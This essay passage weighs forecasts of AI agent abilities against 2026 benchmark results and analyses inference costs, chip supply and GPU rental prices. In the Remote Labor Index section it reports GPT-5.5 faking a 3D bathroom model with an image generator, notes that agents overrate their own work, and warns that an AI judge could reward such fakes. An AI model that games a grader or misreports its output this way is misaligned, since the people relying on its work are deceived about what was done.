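Patel contrasted his date with a forecast he attributed to Douglas and Bricken. In his summary, by the end of 2026 a user would be able to say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would do everything up to filing the return, asking for approval in doubtful cases. In the interview, they were much more cautious. Douglas did not think that an agent could do taxes "with a high degree of trust" by May 2026, though he expected it to be able to click through tax software. For the end of 2026, he said "Absolutely" to expense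 reports and agreed that agents would point out items they were unsure of. He said only that the full tax job could happen by then "if someone cares about it", meaning if a lab trained a model to interpret the tax code, and he expected mistakes. Patel complained during the interview that a forecast with this condition was "not a real prediction", and his essay left the condition out.

The most detailed recent scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of work on a desktop computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks and covers only tasks that need no internet access, so it can't show whether an agent can book a flight. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4 percent, up from 18.1 percent for the company's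 previous model.

| Forecast | Made by and due | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight properly | Erdil ("probably"), end of 2025 | Unsettled. OpenAI's published scores don't separate out flight booking. |
| Apply three effects in a row to a photo in Photoshop | Douglas, May 2026 | Unsettled. OpenAI's scores don't include this task either. |
| Do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work | Douglas, May 2026 | Came true at a 50 percent success rate. Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours in March. |
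| Fill out company expense reports reliably | Douglas, end of 2026 | Due this month. Astra's 41.4 percent on AutomationBench makes "reliably" doubtful. |
| Do a small business's taxes from start to finish | Patel, even odds by 2028 | Not yet due. |

The software forecast did best, even at the bottom of Cotra's confidence interval. Douglas had said that if computer use still lagged far behind software a year later, he might conclude that the labs had stayed focused on software. That exception makes it hard to count slow progress on computer use against him. He also said he would be "extremely surprised" if agents were not at least reasonably robust at computer use by then, and that he would push back his expectations if they weren't.

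### Whole projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closer to real employment than most tests, because its tasks are projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The researchers collected 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The professionals took 11.5 hours on the median project, which cost $200. Each agent receives the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

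The best agent automated 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out in 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, ahead of 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase comes from better conditions. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, up from $30 for the first agents. The newer agents also worked with a second agent that criticized each draft, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

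On these projects, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. If small slips piled up over many steps, the rates would have fallen. Agents finished some work in minutes that takes people hours, yet failed at short jobs such as transcribing music. That looks more like missing skills than low reliability. In Scale Labs' analysis of failed projects, the most common fault was poor quality, in 45.6 percent of cases. However, 35.7 percent were incomplete and 17.6 percent had corrupt or unusable files, and both of those faults could be slips.

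A lack of continual learning also doesn't easily explain the results. A freelancer on a new project doesn't know the client's business either, and the researchers left out projects that required talking to the client. Leaving those projects out probably makes the agents look more capable of doing a whole job than they are.

Training on such projects would be difficult because no program can grade them well. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models, but the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and agents are still weak at operating 3D software. A lab that used such a judge to reward its models would risk training them to fake more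 pictures.

Newer models still fall short of employees at office work. Epoch AI, the research group that Erdil and Besiroglu used to run, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it expects of people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models met the standard for an employee. An employer who used them would still have to pay someone to find and fix their mistakes.

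### What would change Besiroglu's mind

Besiroglu told Patel in April 2025 that he would expect faster progress if, among other things, an agent could download a game too new for its training data to include any guides and play it to the end. Models are now much closer to this. In six months the best ones went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But players have been writing guides to that game for years. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, is a better test of novelty, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on it. Those games are much simpler than a commercial release, so it is still unclear whether an agent could pass Besiroglu's full test.

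The other was revenue. He said that OpenAI reaching $100 billion, which he gave about a 40 percent chance, would not change his view much, but that at $500 billion he would "update quite a lot". Erdil added that people pay trillions of dollars for oil, yet nobody concludes that oil is about to transform the economy.

The writer Benjamin Todd wrote in his October 2026 essay "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" that OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. Annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so the companies had not yet earned that much in twelve months. OpenAI alone was below the lower of Besiroglu's two figures. It is unclear whether he or Erdil would still give the dates they gave in April 2025.

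## Inference cost and the supply of chips

An employer pays for an agent's failures as well as its successes, so an agent can seem expensive because it is unreliable. The cost of a single task is also little help in estimating how many AI workers the world's chips could run.

### The cost of an accepted result

Suppose an agent attempts a task, a person reviews the result, and the agent tries again until the reviewer accepts one. Each attempt costs *i* in inference and *r* in human review, and succeeds with probability *q*. The agent then needs 1/*q* attempts on average, and the expected cost of an accepted result is

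(*i* + *r*) / *q*.

Suppose a person would do a task for $200, while each attempt by an AI agent costs $10 in inference and $50 in review. An agent that succeeds half the time costs $120 per accepted result. One that succeeds a quarter of the time costs $240, and even free inference would only lower that to $200. To be cheaper than the person, the agent has to succeed more than 30 percent of the time, or more than 25 percent if inference is free. A more reliable agent or a quicker way to review its work would therefore help this employer much more than cheaper chips.

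In May 2025 Bricken told Patel he expected people to launch 100 agents at once, and that checking the answers could then be more of a bottleneck than producing them. If software can do the checking, there is no review to pay for, and an agent in this example would need to succeed only one time in 20 to break even.

The formula understates the true cost because it assumes that attempts are independent and that the reviewer catches every failure. An agent that lacks a skill will keep failing, so the employer pays for several attempts and then for a person. A mistake that gets past the reviewer may cost far more than the review did.

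The Remote Labor Index gives a rough real-world example. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and an acceptance rate of 15.8 percent. If it spent the whole budget on every project, inference alone cost about $950 per accepted project, far more than the $200 a client had paid for the median project. At a 90 percent acceptance rate, that cost would fall to about $167.

### How many workers the chips could run

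Even AI agents that never failed would need chips to run on, so the supply of chips limits how many can work at once. In their May 2025 interview, Patel asked Douglas and Bricken whether people underrated this limit. He said the world had about 10 million *H100 equivalents*, units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, and that the scenario *AI 2027* projected 100 million by 2028. Some researchers estimate that an H100 performs about as many operations per second as a human brain. If each AI worker needs one H100 equivalent, the world could run about 10 million of them in 2025 and 100 million in 2028.

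Douglas guessed that an H100 could run a model with 100 billion weights at about 1,000 tokens a second. Patel recalled an unnamed paper that estimated human thought at about 10 tokens a second. At those rates, one H100 could do the thinking of 100 people, and the chips available in 2028 could run 10 billion AI workers.

Both calculations use the same number of chips, so the hundredfold gap comes entirely from how much computing each man allowed for one person's thinking. The brain estimate is about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A language model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10¹² operations per second to produce 10 tokens a second, a five-hundredth of the brain estimate. The gap is 100 rather than 500 because Douglas's 1,000 tokens a second would use only about a fifth of the chip's capacity.

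Douglas's number therefore depends on whether a token from such a model is worth as much as a token of human thought, a condition both men stated. It probably isn't, at least for whole jobs, because agents use many tokens rereading files and reasoning through steps that an experienced employee would skip. But a chip can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. That difference alone would make both estimates about four times too low.

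Before this calculation, Douglas had said that the world might get "tens of millions of geniuses in a data center" in 2028, but not a doubling of its population. The ten billion workers he calculated would more than double it. He still concluded that it was "highly likely we get dramatically inference bottlenecked in 2027 and 2028". Both could be true if employers wanted even more AI workers than the chips could run. Douglas thought companies would respond by making as many chips as they could. The delay would depend on how much they believed in AGI when they planned their factories, and on what happened to Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

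Patel asked about a world in which agents already do real jobs, so Douglas was forecasting a shortage that capable agents would cause. That shortage can't explain why agents replaced so few workers in 2025.

### What a chip could rent for

In his July 2026 essay, Patel argued that computing power could become ten or more times as expensive. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, while the labs' computing power grew only threefold. If both trends continued, Anthropic would have to earn 3.3 times as much from each chip a year later. It could use more of its chips for customers, but that would leave fewer for training. It could also raise its profit margin, which Patel put at over 80 percent for Claude Fable. But if it relied on that alone, computing costs would have to fall from 20 percent of revenue to 6 percent, for a margin of 94 percent, which he called "quite crazy". The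 remaining possibility was that chips would cost more and the labs would pass the increase on to customers.

Patel admitted that nothing guarantees the revenue trend will continue. Even if it does, this argument supports a price rise of about 3.3 times, not ten. He based his case for a larger rise on wages. If one H100 equivalent could do the work of a human software engineer, he wrote, it should rent for over $250,000 a year. A rent of $250,000 a year is $28.54 an hour, counting every hour of the year. Patel called this 15 times the current price, which implies that an H100 then rented for about $1.90 an hour.

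Prices have risen since but remain far below that level. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the median advertised price in mid-October at $3.53, so Patel's figure was eight to ten times as high. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a lower median, $1.60 in November, for a group that includes the H100 and some older models. Newer chips cost more per hour because they do more. Late that month, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 and its B300 at $10.85. Buyers of large, secure blocks of chips may pay extra. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips of this generation, or about $11.20 an hour each, which Patel said was twice the spot price.

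The H100 has gained value, which is unusual because it came out in 2022 and chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and is not related to Dwarkesh Patel, said that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and operate over five years. If newer chips were plentiful, he said, it would rent for about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Instead, some AI labs had signed contracts of two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents had risen 40 percent by April 2026.

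Dylan Patel argued that better models make chips more valuable. New chips are scarce, he said, so the price of an old one depends on what it can produce. GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so the same H100 now produces more tokens, and each is worth more.

Besiroglu had given a similar calculation on the podcast in April 2025 as a reason to expect explosive economic growth. He told Patel that an H100 running software as good as the human brain could earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year, so the chip, which costs about $30,000, would pay for itself within months. He also said that an AI could outdo people at everything and still not speed up growth if it were very expensive or very slow. But he and Erdil didn't argue that the cost of running AI workers was delaying their arrival. Such profitable chips could lead to Besiroglu's growth and lower rents if factories can quickly make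 more of them, or to Patel's high prices if they can't.

### Whether AI engineers would keep their value

Patel himself raised the obvious objection that the world would not pay $250,000 each for an unlimited number of engineers. He replied that economists generally don't expect skilled immigration to lower wages in the long run, because more people means more specialization and innovation. He conceded that this might not hold for a change so large and so fast.

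One reader of Patel's essay argued that workers take years to move into new fields after a wave of immigration, while an employer could copy an AI engineer immediately. Another pointed out that immigrants, unlike AI workers, also spend money. A third wrote that American salaries reflect living costs and limits on immigration that don't apply to chips. Another complaint was that Patel had confused the value of a chip's work with the chip's rental price. If several labs offer equally good AI engineers, competition will push prices down and customers will keep much of the gain.

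These objections are convincing reasons to expect a smaller increase. The market rent depends on the least valuable work that still gets a chip, and with many millions of AI engineers, that work would be worth far less than a top salary. Dylan Patel also told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that engineers would become cheaper if there were a million more of them. But rents could still rise. One reader guessed that the value of a chip's work might fall to $50,000 a year, which is still $5.71 an hour, twice the transaction price in October.

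Patel's figures in that episode make a tenfold increase look hard to sustain. He estimated that a gigawatt of computing power could support about a million office workers. At $100,000 each, their work would be worth $100 billion a year. A gigawatt normally rents for $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so a tenfold increase would take at least the full value of the work, leaving no profit for the lab and no savings for the employer. Patel thought full AGI would be worth several times more per gigawatt, and a tenfold increase would be affordable only in that case.

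High rents would also change which workers get replaced. At $20 an hour, a price Patel considered in his essay, renting a chip around the clock costs $175,200 a year. Replacing an engineer who earns $250,000 could save money at that price, but replacing office workers who earn $60,000 would not unless one chip did the work of three of them.

But an employer pays the rent multiplied by the chip time the job takes, and the chip time has been falling. Patel predicted that expensive chips would price out low-value uses such as AI-generated short videos. A reader answered that the computing needed for a given quality of output falls faster than rents could rise, so existing uses would get cheaper. The comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-4 suggests that the reader may be right about work that AI can already do. It is weaker evidence about whole jobs, which may need larger models and many more tokens.

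### How fast supply can grow

Patel attributed the threefold annual growth in computing power to three factors: better chip designs and manufacturing (1.4-fold), new factories (1.2-fold), and a shift of advanced production from phones and other devices to AI (1.8-fold). The shift can't continue for long. By his figures, AI already takes 60 percent of the output of one leading manufacturing process and will take 86 percent by the end of 2027. Going from 60 percent to 100 would multiply AI's share by only 1.67, less than the shift now contributes in a year. Without the shift, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

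In their 2026 episode, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel why the potential revenue from AI chips wouldn't lead somebody to build more factories. By his estimate, investing about $6 billion in chip factories adds enough capacity to make a gigawatt of chips every year. If each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, the chips would bring in $1.5 trillion over five years.

Dylan Patel agreed that the supply of chips would grow, but slowly. Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML needs mirrors from Carl Zeiss, a German optics company. Zeiss had only recently accepted that it should plan for about 100 machines a year by 2030. Patel didn't expect much faster expansion within the next few years, because every supplier in the chain would have to be persuaded and paid to expand. He forecast that the world would add 30 gigawatts of AI computing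 in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028, which would bring the total to more than 200.

By the rule of a million workers per gigawatt, that would be 200 million AI workers at the end of 2028, twice Patel's estimate from 2025. But Dylan Patel said labs had used roughly 40 percent of their chips to serve customers, 50 percent for research and 10 percent for developing the models themselves. If all the world's chips were split that way, there would be 80 million AI workers instead.

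He also expected the customers' share to fall, a view he called "very non-consensus". He argued that labs would rather use their chips to build a better model, because it would earn more later. Anthropic kept adding computing power every month while its monthly revenue gains had leveled off, so he inferred that more of the new chips must be going to research. This evidence is indirect, since lower prices could also have kept revenue gains from growing. In his July essay, Patel had described the opposite trend, with the share of computing spent on inference rising from a quarter at OpenAI in 2024 to around half. If Dylan Patel is right, labs will hold back chips from customers just as agents become good enough to use them.

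His price forecast was much lower than Patel's. He thought most computing power would still rent for less than $20 billion per gigawatt at the end of 2027, because data center companies need a signed customer before they can borrow to build. Most of the supply is therefore priced years ahead. Companies that build first and sell later, as SpaceX did, can charge $25 billion to $40 billion. He thought the labs would have to pay $25 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt in 2028 to get the share of new chips they want. That would be roughly two to five times the normal rent, and he doubted they could pay it if regulators kept them from releasing their best models.

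### Larger models cost more to run

The cost of running an agent also depends on how its makers try to overcome its weaknesses. Bricken expects larger models to learn from fewer examples, but told Patel that anyone who wants AGI will have to "pay more inference for it". Douglas thought there was a limit, because a model with 100 trillion weights would be so slow that its better learning would not make up for it. Larger models also make reinforcement learning more expensive, because every practice attempt requires inference.

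Douglas's earlier calculation shows how quickly the cost could rise. If a chip's speed is inversely proportional to the number of weights the model uses for each token, an H100 that produces 1,000 tokens a second with 100 billion weights would produce 10 with 10 trillion. At that size, one chip does the thinking of one person, the ratio Patel assumed. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, the chip would cost about $24,000 a year. With 100 trillion weights, each AI worker would need ten chips and cost about $240,000 a year, close to the pay of Patel's software engineer. If agents need models that large to learn as well as people, the obstacle will become cost rather than capability.

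Many models reduce this expense by using only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has about 700 billion weights and uses about 37 billion at a time.

### The cost of a personal model

An AI that learns on the job by changing its weights would also be expensive because its requests couldn't be processed together with other users' requests. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and this takes the same time for one user as for a thousand. AI companies therefore process many users' requests together, which engineers call *batching*. In *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (April 2026), Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, told Patel that the cost can be a thousand times higher without batching. He compared a batch to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it is full. (Patel is an investor in MatX.)

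The time spent reading weights doesn't depend on the number of requests, *B*, but the time spent on calculation grows with it. Adding requests costs almost nothing until the two times are equal, which happens at about

*B* = 300 × (total weights / active weights).

The 300 is the ratio of calculating speed to memory speed on most of these chips. Pope multiplied it by 8, the ratio he used for the weights in DeepSeek's model, to get a batch of 2,400, though the sizes he quoted would give about 5,700. Including the time needed to read each user's context, which he left out, would make the best batch even larger.

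If every user had a separately updated model, requests from different users couldn't share a reading of the weights. In his August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that serving an individual alone might cost 100 times as much or more. At 100 times the cost, inference in the $200 task above would rise from $10 to $1,000 per attempt, and even an agent that never failed would cost more than the person. A large company could fill its own batches with requests from thousands of employees and agents, but an employer of Patel's size couldn't. The biggest firms may therefore be the first able to afford an AI that really learns their business.

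Written notes only partly avoid the problem, because the chip also has to read each user's context separately. An agent with months of notes in its context window costs more to run with each page added.

A cheaper alternative is an *adapter*, a small set of added weights like those the startup Engram trains for each team. All users could then share the model's main weights, and the chip would read only the adapters separately for each user. Suppose each adapter is a thousandth of the model's size and a batch contains 2,400 users, each with a different adapter. The chip would read the main model once and adapters totaling 2.4 times its size, so memory traffic would be 3.4 times that of an ordinary batch, far less than a hundredfold increase. Patel mentioned adapters only briefly and left open whether they could hold everything an AI would need to know about a company.
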